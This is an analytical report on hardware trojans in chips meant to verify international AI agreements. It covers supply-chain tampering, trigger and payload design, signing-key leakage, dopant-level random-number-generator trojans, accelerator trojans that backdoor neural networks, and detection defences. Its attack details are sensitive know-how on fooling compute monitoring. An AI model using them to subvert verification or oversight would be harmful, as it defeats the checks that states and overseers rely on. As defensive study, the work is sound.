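# Hardware trojans and design backdoors in chips that verify AI agreements

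## What a verification chip does and who could tamper with it

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that makes it do something its users did not agree to. Concern grew as chip companies stopped making their own chips and began sending designs to factories in other countries, where they cannot watch the work. Tehranipoor (2021), in *Hardware Trojan*, a lecture at the University of Florida, names military, aerospace, financial and transport electronics among the likely targets. If states conclude international agreements on AI, the chips that report to one state what another state's computers have been doing would be another likely target.

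AI agreements may need verification chips because computation is hard to see from outside. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its machines are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that must show its compliance the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. Under some agreements, each state would be both. A verification chip is any chip that measures, signs or reports facts about computing hardware so that the verifier can check them. The chip's vendor here means the company that designs and sells it, together with any government able to compel that company. It matters a good deal whether the vendor is on the prover's side, the verifier's side or neither.

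### The jobs proposed for these chips

Some proposals put the verification inside the AI chip. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. An attestation is a signed message that describes the software and firmware (low-level built-in code) the chip is running. The small part of the chip that guards the key is called the root of trust, because every other assurance depends on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggests that AI chips could sign certificates stating, for instance, that a model came from particular code and training data.

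*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a separate small processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. The processor would check the AI chip's work against an agreed rule and sign a certificate that the work passed, so the owner would not have to show the model to anyone. The design goals include having no backdoors, defined as hidden means of surveillance or control. A separate goal is to have no security flaws that someone left in on purpose.

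Other proposals monitor the AI chip's communications without modifying the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device that all traffic between a data centre and the outside world must pass through. The device computes hashes of that traffic. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from data of any length. Any change to the data changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that gives the same string. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and challenges the prover to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where both sides can check that the declared computation yields it.

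The verifier needs to challenge only a small random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance of exposing a prover who has misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was. This calculation holds only if the device hashed all the traffic correctly.

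Some chips would mainly protect keys. A registry of AI chips needs each chip to have an identity that nobody can copy, and a private key inside the chip can provide one. Harack and colleagues also discuss "liveness pings", in which the verifier sends a chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. The chip's answer shows that it is still in place and that its root of trust is unchanged. If the prover has secretly copied the key, any computer with the copy can answer instead of the chip.

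Little verification hardware exists in a form that a treaty could rely on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones treaty verification needs most are the least mature. One of them is a meter on the AI chip that counts its operations. Ansari compares three ways to build it: scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, putting a single guarantee processor in an enclosure, or reusing the debugging counters already in Nvidia's chips. Each small block would need fewer than 40,000 of the chip's 80 billion transistors, which suggests that a saboteur would have to change very little silicon. Most of these devices are still only designs, so evidence about how someone might subvert them has to come from other kinds of chip.

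In a hypothetical design, a single chip sits where a data centre's cables connect to the outside world. It hashes all traffic in both directions, and once a day it signs a report of the hashes with a private key that is never supposed to leave the chip. The prover runs the data centre and the verifier receives the report. Both must trust this one chip, a requirement that the design by Cankaya and colleagues tries to avoid.

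### From code to silicon

Engineers first describe the chip in a hardware description language, which looks much like computer code. For the traffic-hashing chip, this code would define the network connections, the hashing circuit, the signing circuit and the memory that holds the key. Few companies write all of it themselves. Most buy ready-made circuit blocks, called IP cores, from other firms, and they may hire another firm to add circuitry that makes the finished chip easier to test.

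Design software then translates the text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, mostly by placing standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of single gates, and running wires between them. The foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, copies the layout onto masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer onto a wafer. Technicians test the chips on the wafer, cut them apart, seal them in packages and test them again. Then someone loads the keys and the firmware. After the sale, the vendor can usually still send firmware updates, which the chip accepts if they carry the vendor's signature.

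Each step lets different people in.

| Step | Who has access | What they could do to the traffic-hashing chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware description code | The design team, an outside design firm | Write a trojan into the source text |
| IP cores | The firm that sells the core | Hide a trojan in the signing circuit, for example |
| Test circuitry | The firm that adds it, which sees the whole design | Add hidden circuits among the test circuits |
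| Netlist and layout | Layout engineers, the makers of the design software | Change gates after the designers have reviewed their text |
| Masks and silicon | The foundry | Add, remove or alter gates and wires |
| Testing | The test company | Pass chips that it knows to be altered |
| Packaging and shipping | The packaging firm, the carriers | Swap in a different piece of silicon |
| Loading of keys | Whoever runs the loading station | Keep a copy of the signing key |
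| Firmware updates | Whoever holds the vendor's update key | Replace the code that compiles the report |

Researchers disagree on how many of these steps to count. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) divides a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration of bought-in parts, manufacturing, testing, provisioning (the loading of keys and other data), use and end of life. According to the paper, an attacker can insert a trojan only during design, integration or manufacturing. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* also includes attacks at the testing and distribution stages.

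Part of the gap comes from definition. The NIST paper's example covers only new circuits in the silicon, which is too narrow a definition for a verification chip. A technician who copies the signing key at the loading station can forge any report from the chip without changing its circuits.

### Triggers, payloads and who gains

A trojan that misbehaved all the time would soon be noticed, so most designs in the literature combine a trigger, which controls when the trojan acts, with a payload, which does the harm. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes the two usual kinds of trigger. A combinational trigger fires when a particular pattern of ones and zeros appears on a set of wires at the same time. A sequential trigger has a little memory and fires when particular values arrive one after another.

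*VeriChat* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for checking chip designs, gives a short example of a sequential trojan. The trojan sits in a third-party encryption circuit, and three particular bytes in a row trigger it. It then leaks the secret key through the output for a status light over eight clock cycles. Three bytes can take 2<sup>24</sup> values, about 17 million, so a random input has about a 6 in 100 million chance of triggering the trojan per cycle.

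Those odds favour the attacker in a short test of an encryption circuit, but they would be hopeless on the traffic-hashing chip. A single link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, so if the traffic looks random, any given three-byte sequence appears about 700 times a second. The trojan would fire so often that somebody would notice. An attacker would need a much longer sequence, which takes more circuitry to recognise, and an inspector would have a chance of finding that extra circuitry.

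The most obvious payload for the traffic-hashing chip is a false report. When the chip receives the trigger signal, it leaves certain traffic out of the hashes, or substitutes hashes of harmless traffic, and signs the result as usual. The prover's state can then send the results of a forbidden training run out through the monitored cable. Random challenges will not help the verifier, because the hidden traffic has no hash to challenge. An independent measurement of the same cable would help, since its totals would not match the report.

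The damage from a leaked signing key is harder to notice. A prover who obtains the key can sign whatever reports it likes on an ordinary computer. Keys are so small that almost any irregularity in a chip's behaviour can leak one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that someone who controls only the number of packets sent in each hundredth of a second on a 100-gigabit link can convey up to about 19 bits per interval. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about a seventh of a second.

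The verifier's state could use a leaked key to forge a report that makes the prover look guilty, and a trojan that can leak the key can also leak pieces of the prover's traffic. A vendor that keeps a copy of the key has leverage over both sides. The gateway design counters leaks through packet timing by holding packets and releasing them on a fixed schedule. Two different reports for the same day, both validly signed with the same key, may also reveal that the key was copied.

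A payload could also shut the chip down, which would cut off the data centre because all of its traffic runs through the device. The verifier's state, or the vendor's, might want to be able to do this in a crisis. The prover's state might want a milder version, in which the chip appears to fail by accident and the agreement lets traffic bypass it until it is repaired. A shutdown is the easiest payload to notice but perhaps the hardest to attribute, because computing hardware fails constantly. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day among 200,000 AI chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that losing contact with a chip is not a reliable sign of tampering.

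### When insiders at several stages cooperate

The attackers described so far work alone, but an attack can be more severe when people at several stages collude. The NIST paper gives a severity score of 10 to collusion between the designer, the integrator (who combines the bought-in parts) and the manufacturer. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer.

A hostile designer is a greater threat than a hostile manufacturer, according to Rekhi and colleagues, because designers know the inside of the chip and can choose a trigger that ordinary use and testing will almost never hit. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into somebody else's layout, which is easier to detect. The threat from an integrator falls between the two. Rekhi and colleagues also single out testing as a stage that a buyer must secure, since a corrupt tester can approve altered chips.

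The numbers should not carry much weight. They rank the combinations by judgement, and the paper states that the scale is relative and does not measure how much worse one combination is than another. The paper also argues that collusion raises the threat because more colluders insert more trojans, making it more likely that at least one escapes detection. This argument fits a treaty badly, because a verifier who finds one trojan in a chip would presumably reject the chip. If a chip has three trojans, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 27%, but the chance that inspectors find at least one is 99.9%. A careful state would rather hide a single trojan and use its other accomplices to protect it, for instance by having a tester never try the trigger.

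Collusion makes exposure more likely because more people know about the tampering, and the scale leaves this out. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would by default notice a change to the masks of an existing chip, because the process requires several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail. Any of them could talk. This offers some protection when a foundry would have to alter a design it received from someone else. It offers less when the trojan was in the design from the start, because the foundry's staff would then be making exactly what the paperwork specifies.

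### When the designer is a suspect too

*Hardware Trojans* (Xiao, Forte and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field's first decade, sorts threats by which parties the defender can trust: the seller of IP cores, the developer who puts the chip together and the foundry. Each may be honest or dishonest, which gives seven combinations with at least one dishonest party. Academic work has concentrated on the case where only the foundry is dishonest. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) is typical. Its threat model treats every step of the design and the later testing as trusted, and only fabrication as untrusted, on the grounds that chip factories are so expensive that most companies have to use someone else's.

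One exception is *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018), which treats all bought-in cores and the firms that add test circuitry as untrusted. It still assumes that the company that assembles the chip is honest, and that company searches for trojans. Nearly all of the usual settings include an honest party who knows what the chip is supposed to be and can compare what came back with what was ordered.

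A verifier that relies on a chip from the prover's side has no trusted party to turn to. Xiao and colleagues label the case in which nobody is trustworthy "commercial-off-the-shelf component", a term for an ordinary purchase. Baker and colleagues describe the political version, in which a government coordinates the designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users of AI chips against a foreign verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally consider.

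The verifier therefore has to establish both that the silicon matches the design the vendor handed over and that the design itself is free of backdoors. An inspector can test the match by taking sample chips apart and comparing them with the design, but this comparison won't reveal a trojan that is already in the design.

Checking the design is in some ways the more awkward of the two checks. Publishing the design of the root of trust helps, but Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must still confirm that the published circuit does its job inside the larger chip and is not a decoy, with the real decisions made elsewhere. A vendor could also plant a backdoor that looks like an ordinary flaw and, if someone found it, call it a mistake. According to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite, people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security features of Intel's and AMD's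 chips that protect confidential computing and roots of trust.

A hostile designer also undermines other things that buyers normally take for granted. The designer usually holds the authority to sign firmware updates, so the agreement needs a way to revoke that key. The verifier checks an attestation against a reference value for the correct firmware, and that value normally comes from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce it together. If the vendor understates an AI chip's speed on the data sheet, every estimate of how much computing the prover could have done will be too low.

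If a cheat requires thousands of altered AI chips, an inspector who examines a few dozen at random has a fair chance of finding one. Sampling gives weaker protection against tampering with the traffic-hashing chip, because one altered unit at the right cable is enough. Harack and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot protect a system that a single bad component would compromise. They would prefer that rival states design and build the critical parts together. For the most advanced chips, they expect fierce resistance to this, since joint work would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

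According to Cankaya and colleagues, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that no single checking technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. Vendors also cannot patch a trojan out of silicon after delivery. Discussing flaws in AI chips generally, Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

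### Who buys the chip, and who holds it

Some verification chips are at greater risk than others. Baker and colleagues find that heavy precautions are most needed when the verifier distrusts the hardware's suppliers and the prover operates the hardware. AI chips that report on themselves will often meet both conditions, but a separate monitoring device need not. The verifier can buy the device from a supplier it chooses and can favour security over speed, which the maker of an AI chip has little commercial reason to do. If the verifier also runs the device on its own premises, it controls the inputs, which gives it a better chance of keeping a trigger signal out. It can also run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and look for disagreement, which exposes a backdoor unless the suppliers have coordinated theirs.

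These steps protect the verifier against false reports, but they give the prover reason to worry about leaks and shutdowns. To the prover, a chip that the verifier chose, bought and trusts is a foreign device attached to the most valuable data centre in the country. Baker and colleagues list measures that could reassure the prover: simple, open designs that both sides use and have examined, physical scans of the devices with a full tear-down of a random few, and strict limits on how much data a device can send out. They add that these measures would be challenging.

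## How a trojan stays dormant: the Illinois malicious processor and the A2 analog trigger

How well a verifier can keep a trigger signal away from a chip depends on the trigger's form, and two demonstrations on working processors cover much of the range. The Illinois processor's trigger responds to a string of bytes in a network packet. The A2 trigger is a capacitor small enough to fit into a gap in someone else's finished chip layout.

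### A processor that takes orders by network packet

King, Tucek and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, made two altered versions of the open-source Leon3 processor. They changed its hardware description code and ran the altered design on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure, so they did not need a foundry. The processor ran Linux and had an Ethernet connection.

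The first hidden circuit in the Illinois malicious processor adds 959 logic gates to the original 1,787,958, an increase of 0.05%. It monitors the data moving through the processor for a preset sequence of bytes. When the sequence appears, the processor starts letting ordinary programs access the operating system's memory. A program containing the sequence can then give itself full administrator rights, but the attacker first needs a way to run that program on the machine.

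The second circuit, of 1,341 gates (0.08%), removes this requirement. It lets the processor run hidden firmware from a reserved part of its cache, the small fast memory on the chip, where other software can't read it. To install the firmware, the attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system reads the packet to verify its checksum, which passes the bytes through the processor and fires the trigger. The processor then loads the rest of the packet as firmware before the operating system discards the packet. In the demonstration, the firmware let in anyone who typed the password "letmein" and removed itself after a successful login.

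A user of the machine would have noticed little. Logging in through the backdoor and copying the password file slowed other programs by an average of 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when the researchers did the same with the real password. The slowdown rose to 13% if the hidden firmware ran all the time, as it would have to in an attack that collects other users' passwords. King and colleagues tried that attack only in simulation.

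The login backdoor is easier to spot in the source text, where it added 117 lines to a description of about 11,200, and a careful reviewer might ask what they were for. An attacker at the foundry can't edit that text and would have to fit more than a thousand gates into a layout that someone else has already packed with components.

### A trigger made from a capacitor

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) set out to build a trojan that a foundry could add and that was small but still had a trigger. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues explain that the logic used to hide a trojan from tests usually makes it large enough for inspection to catch, while a small trojan without that logic is always on, so testing catches it.

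A digital trigger that counts events needs memory and arithmetic circuits, which take up space. A2 instead counts with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The attacker connects it to a wire that rarely switches in normal use. Each time the wire goes from 0 to 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor. That charge leaks away within microseconds, so occasional switching leaves the capacitor almost empty. If the wire switches fast enough for long enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold, and a gate forces one chosen bit in the processor to a new value.

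The charge arrives through a second, smaller capacitor, which fills from the power supply and then shares its charge with the main one. Let *C*<sub>u</sub> be the capacitance of the small capacitor, *C*<sub>m</sub> that of the main one, *V* the supply voltage and *V*<sub>0</sub> the voltage already on the main capacitor. Each switch then adds

Δ*V* = *C*<sub>u</sub>(*V* − *V*<sub>0</sub>) / (*C*<sub>u</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

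Each switch raises the voltage less as the capacitor fills. Without leakage, the voltage after *n* switches would be *V*[1 − (*C*<sub>m</sub>/(*C*<sub>u</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>))<sup>*n*</sup>]. If the main capacitor were nine times the size of the small one, the voltage would pass half the supply voltage at the seventh switch. Leakage sets a minimum switching rate, because at slower rates as much charge escapes between switches as arrives.

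Yang and colleagues put A2 into the OR1200, another open-source processor, and had a foundry make the chip in a 65-nanometre process. They tapped a wire that signals a division by zero. Ordinary programs rarely divide by zero repeatedly, but the attack program does it 500 times in a loop. The attack targeted the bit that records whether the current program has the operating system's privileges. A second version required two wires to switch alternately, which makes accidental activation even rarer.

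The smaller trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about the size of one of the larger standard cells, on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres. A digital counter built for the same job used 91 cells and took up about thirty times the area. The attack escalated privileges on all ten chips the researchers tested, at each of six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. When the tapped wire switched 120 million times a second, the smaller trigger fired after 7.4 switches on average. In simulations, the trigger delayed the wire's signal by 1.2 picoseconds, compared with the processor's clock period of about 4,000 picoseconds.

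None of the five ordinary benchmark programs triggered the trojan. That is a small sample, but an accidental activation would rarely have hurt the attacker, since most software runs the same with or without extra privileges. An attacker who wanted to falsify hashes in the traffic-hashing chip would have to be more careful, because an accidental activation would produce a wrong hash for innocent traffic, which a random challenge could expose.

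### What the attacker must control later

| Kind of trigger | What the attacker must control later | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of signals | Inputs that set several wires at the same moment | A gate joining wires that otherwise have nothing to do with one another |
| Sequence | Data that reach the chip in the right order | Extra memory elements to record progress through the sequence |
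| Counter or clock | Nothing, as long as the chip keeps running | A long counter that switches constantly |
| Physical condition | Temperature or supply voltage; for ageing, nothing | Components whose electrical properties depart from the specification |
| Outside signal | A source of sound, light or radio waves within range | Components that respond to that signal |
| Always on | Nothing, except a way to collect whatever leaks | A constant effect on outputs, power use or reliability |

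A2 is hard to place in the table. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, put analog trojans in their own class but add that they can be modeled as a type of sequential trojan, because the trigger event has to happen many times. A digital sequential trigger stores its progress in flip-flops, which are one-bit memory elements, and Jain and colleagues describe a way to find these with a laser. Designers link a chip's flip-flops into a chain for factory testing. If a foundry added a trojan's flip-flops to that chain, the chip would fail the test, so the foundry has to leave them out. An infrared laser aimed at the back of the chip can map every flip-flop that follows the clock, then map only those that pass a test pattern along the chain. Any flip-flop missing from the second map is suspect. This method can't detect A2's trigger, which has no flip-flops,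 and a hostile designer could evade it by including the trojan's flip-flops in the chain.

Counters suit an attacker who expects no access to the chip after delivery, but the attacker cannot control when the attack happens. A counter with 55 flip-flops on a one-gigahertz clock takes more than a year to run out, far longer than any factory test. Unless the chip has permanent memory, switching off the power resets the counter, so a verifier could keep this kind of trigger from firing by restarting the device every week.

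Heat makes A2's capacitor leak faster, and Yang and colleagues note that an attacker could tune the trigger to fire only in the cold. They also describe two earlier designs from other researchers. In one, a dip in the supply voltage sets off the payload. In the other, the foundry alters its manufacturing process so that transistors wear out early. The attacker can't choose which of those chips will fail or when, but a defender would have to measure many chips destructively to prove what had happened. A prover that runs a data centre controls its cooling and power supply, so a verification chip there would need its own temperature and voltage limits, and an alarm for when either goes outside them.

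The best evidence that outside signals can trigger a trojan comes from *SenTrojan*, in which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered 14 sensors so that a particular sound, ultrasound, laser or electromagnetic signal would activate hidden circuitry. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average. Depending on the design, the sensor froze at a false value, gave readings of the attacker's choosing or stopped working. Some triggers required the signal to last longer than a brief factory test. These trojans are extra or altered components in the sensor's circuitry, so they are far larger than A2. A sealed enclosure around a verification chip may rely on sensors to detect drilling or opening, and an attacker who could freeze such a sensor at its normal reading could open the enclosure undetected.

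Always-on trojans need no signal to activate them. Yang and colleagues cite an early example, built from about 100 gates, that made an encryption chip's power use vary with its secret key. The attacker has to get close enough to measure the power use. The effect is also present during every test, so it must be faint enough to pass for noise.

### Backdoors split between a model and a chip

Planting a trojan in an AI accelerator is difficult because the chip's maker doesn't know which models it will run. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a trojan that leaves the factory with no target model programmed into it. After delivery, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, works out the smallest set of changes that would give it a backdoor, and loads those changes into the trojan through a hidden programming interface. The accelerator can't hold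 a whole model, so the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) stream in from outside. The trojan checks for the parameters it has to change and replaces them with the altered values as they arrive.

Warnecke and colleagues built this into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running a model that recognises traffic signs. Swapping 30 parameters, 0.069% of the total, made the model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covered 6.25% of the picture. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and didn't slow it down. If 30 parameters are 0.069% of the total, the model has only about 43,000, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. The same attack on a large model might need to swap more parameters, which would take more silicon to store.

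Examining the stored model won't reveal the backdoor, because that copy never changes and its hash still matches. A chip with this trojan could therefore certify that a declared model had produced an output that came from a slightly different model. However, the chip uses the altered parameters for every input, so they may shift the exact numbers even where the final answer stays the same. A verifier could detect the shift by rerunning the computation on another supplier's hardware, if the shift is larger than the ordinary rounding differences between chips.

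*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that removes that advantage. The attacker alters at most three of the model's neurons (its basic computing units) so that they produce unusually large values when a picture contains the trigger, such as a small red square. On an unaltered chip, the model still classifies the picture correctly. On the altered chip, one small trojan monitors a few bits of those neurons' values, and when the large values appear, a second trojan changes the final scores so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Rerunning ordinary inputs on other hardware would not reveal the attack, because the altered chip interferes only when the trigger is present.

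The attack succeeded every time on three standard image collections and added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. Amgain and colleagues call the hardware trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests. They argue that its effect would disappear among normal manufacturing differences and that nobody could try enough inputs to hit the trigger. This may well be right about power measurements and random testing, but it applies much less to an inspector who can read the netlist, where circuitry that connects three particular neurons to the final scores would be hard to justify.

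### When the prover supplies the data

The attack by King and colleagues relied on the operating system reading packets before discarding them. The traffic-hashing chip is even more exposed, because it must process every byte on the cable, and the prover chooses most of the outgoing bytes. If the prover's side planted the trojan, it can send the trigger inside an ordinary file transfer.

The trigger would not have to be long. On a 100-gigabit link full of random-looking data, any given eight-byte sequence turns up by chance about once in 47 years, and a 16-byte sequence practically never. King and colleagues fitted a sequence detector and its payload into 959 gates, so lengthening the trigger by a few bytes would add little circuitry for an inspector to find. The trojan could also leave the trigger out of the hashes.

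The verifier's side can reach the chip over the network. Anyone on the internet can send a data centre an unsolicited packet or query an AI service that runs there, and the chip would have to process both. A prover that fears a hidden shutdown command therefore cannot keep it out by vetting its own staff and machines.

Scrambling the data before it reaches the hashing chip would help. A circuit from a different supplier could combine the traffic with random bits that neither side learns until afterwards, so nobody could make a chosen sequence appear at the chip's input. The verifier could still check the hashes later by repeating the scrambling. Both sides would have to trust the scrambling circuit, but it could be much simpler than the hashing chip.

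Scrambling doesn't change the timing or length of packets, so an A2-style trigger could still use those. In a network chip, the equivalent of repeated division by zero might be a rapid burst of malformed packets. The scrambling circuit could discard these packets if its designers had anticipated a trigger on the wire they switch.

### Defences against analog triggers

Yang and colleagues thought that measuring current or temperature, or looking at the chip, was unlikely to reveal a single gate among 100,000. They recommended using trusted circuits to check the behaviour of untrusted ones while the chip runs. Researchers have since proposed several defences specifically against A2, so it is no longer accurate to call it "undetectable", although much of the evidence for these defences comes from simulation.

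*R2D2* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that counts how often selected wires switch and raises an alarm when one switches too often within a set time. In simulation, the monitor raised the alarm before the trojan could fire, because its threshold was 64 switches and the trojan needed 180. The trojans in Yang's chips needed only 7 to 14 switches on average at room temperature. To catch those, a monitor would have to include the trigger wire among those it monitors and use a far lower threshold, at the risk of more false alarms.

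In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2023) surround a chip's most sensitive wires with guard wires to try to stop the foundry from connecting the trojan. To get through, the foundry would have to delete, move or bend a guard wire. Deleting one breaks a circuit, and moving one changes the interference between it and the wire it protects. Bending one makes it longer, which an engineer can detect by sending a pulse down the wire and timing the reflections. The guard wires added about 1% overhead on 45-nanometre layouts. They protect only the wires that the designers marked as sensitive and the wires that feed into them.

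A third approach forces the trigger to fire during factory testing. *Guaranteed Activation of Capacitive Trojan Triggers During Post Production Test* (2022) proposes pulsing the chip's power supply so that charge reaches the hidden capacitor by another path, whether or not the attacker's wire is switching. This activates the trojan, producing effects that ordinary measurements could detect. In circuit simulations, the method worked even on the smallest triggers.

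The paper *DELTA* presents a newer analog trigger meant to evade both the R2D2 monitor and a similar scheme called BIAS. It accepts that both were effective against earlier designs. The new trigger does not need a rarely switching wire, so a monitor that watches only such wires may miss it.

The monitor and the guard wires both depend on an honest designer to include them. A hostile vendor doesn't need A2, because it can write a digital trigger into the design's source code. Analog triggers are a greater worry for a chip that rival states design together and then send to a foundry that one of them can influence. Both sides then have the original layout, and they can agree in advance which wires to guard and which tests to run when the chips come back.

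## Leaking or weakening keys: the altered random number generator and Dual_EC

A trojan that exposes the signing key has to succeed only once, whereas one that falsifies hashes has to act every time the prover wants to hide something, which gives the verifier another chance to catch it each time. Once the key is exposed, the chip itself can work correctly from then on, because the prover runs the network that carries the chip's reports and can replace any of them with a forgery.

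An attacker who can guess a chip's key doesn't need to extract it. A chip makes its key from random numbers, which it usually generates in two stages. An entropy source turns physical noise into a small supply of random bits, and an algorithm called a pseudorandom generator stretches them into a long stream. Anyone who knows the generator's internal state can calculate its next outputs. Many signature schemes also use a new secret random number for every signature, so a weak generator can reveal the key long after the chip has made it.

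### Freezing bits inside a random number generator

Most of the trojans in the previous section added components, but Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, weakened a random number generator without adding any transistors or wires. They changed only the doping, the traces of other elements that a foundry implants in silicon to make it conduct. One type of dopant produces n-type silicon and another produces p-type, and a logic gate needs both in the right places. Swapping the types at certain contacts permanently connects the gate's output to the power supply and disconnects it from ground, so the gate outputs 1 whatever its input. The opposite swap makes a gate that always outputs 0. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stay as the designer drew them.

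Becker and colleagues applied this to a design derived from the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, working with layouts and simulations. The last stage of that generator has two 128-bit registers, *K* and *c*. To produce a random number *r*, it adds 1 to *c* and encrypts the result with the standard cipher AES, using *K* as the key:

*r* = AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*c* + 1).

The generator then encrypts two more values of *c* and mixes the results into both registers. It also occasionally mixes in fresh bits from the entropy source. An attacker who knows neither register has to guess among 2<sup>128</sup> possible values of *r*.

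The trojan first freezes all 128 bits of *K* at values the attacker chose. *r* would still vary with *c*, so the trojan also freezes 128 − *n* bits of *c*. Only *n* bits can now change, so *r* can take at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> values. The attacker knows *K* and the frozen part of *c*, and can list every possible *r* by running AES on each combination of the remaining bits. Fresh noise doesn't help the victim, because it can't change the frozen bits.

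With *n* = 32, the foundry has to freeze 224 of the 256 flip-flops that hold the two registers. The trojan alters four of the 32 transistors in each of these flip-flops, or 896 in total. The other 28 in each flip-flop keep switching, and the altered chip's power use stays close to normal.

Suppose the traffic-hashing chip derives its signing key from one such number. The attacker computes the public key for each of the 2<sup>32</sup> candidates, about 4.3 billion, until one matches the chip's real public key. If one processor core can try 50,000 keys a second, searching them all takes one core about a day and a thousand cores 86 seconds. On average, the attacker finds the right key in half that time.

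A larger *n* makes the search slower, but it also makes the trojan harder to notice because the generator takes longer to repeat an output. With only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible outputs, the first repeat is likely after roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> numbers, by the birthday paradox.

| Unfrozen bits, *n* | Full search with a thousand cores | Numbers drawn for an even chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86 seconds | 77,000 (1.2 megabytes) |
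| 48 | 65 days | 20 million (320 megabytes) |
| 64 | 12,000 years | 5 billion (81 gigabytes) |
| 128 (no trojan) | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> years | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

### Why the chip's own tests pass

Intel's design tests itself whenever it powers up. It disconnects the entropy source, feeds in a fixed stream of bits, and compares a 32-bit checksum of the last four outputs with a stored value. A frozen register gives the wrong outputs, but the attacker can look for frozen values that still produce the right checksum. Each choice has a one in 2<sup>32</sup> chance of passing, so a few billion tries in a simulator will find one that does. The test still catches ordinary manufacturing faults, which helps the attacker, because a test that never failed a chip would look odd.

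A longer checksum would have stopped this attack. With 128 bits, the attacker would need about 2<sup>128</sup> tries and would also have to sabotage the test circuit.

The trojan also passed every test in NIST's standard statistical suite at *n* = 32. Those tests check for bias and short patterns, which AES output doesn't show even when the inputs differ in only a few bits. They don't check for repeats of whole 128-bit numbers. Becker and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot distinguish the altered design from a clean one, but this seems too strong for *n* = 32, because an inspector with a few megabytes of output would almost certainly see a repeat.

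The chip's designers can also make the attack harder by hashing two successive outputs together to make the key. Under light load, Intel's generator mixes in fresh noise after every output, so the attacker would have to search 64 unknown bits instead of 32. The attacker could set *n* to 16 to bring the search back down to 32 bits, but the outputs would then start to repeat after about 300 draws.

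An inspector can run these checks only if the chip gives access to the numbers. Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a mailing-list reply to Becker's work, argued that chip companies should expose the raw output of their hardware generators. An inspector could then calculate what the later stages should produce and compare it with their actual output. Intel had deliberately left test ports out of its generator because attackers could use them too. A treaty could resolve this conflict by having inspectors test sample chips with open ports, provided the samples are otherwise identical to the chips in service.

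### Making the dopants visible

Becker and colleagues thought it impractical to identify the dopants in a design with millions of transistors. Within a year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, identified dopants on a small scale with a scanning electron microscope, which fires electrons at the chip and counts those that come off. At a suitable beam energy, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. A contact connected to a large conducting region draws in replacement electrons and looks bright, while a contact above only a small one stays charged, pulls escaping electrons back and looks dark. The size of the region depends on the dopant under the contact and on the type of silicon around it, called the well.

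Sugawara and colleagues polished a test chip down to its contact layer. The function of each cell on the chip depended only on its dopants, a technique that prevents copying and works the same way as Becker's trojan. The cells were almost indistinguishable under an optical microscope, but with an electron microscope the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and well.
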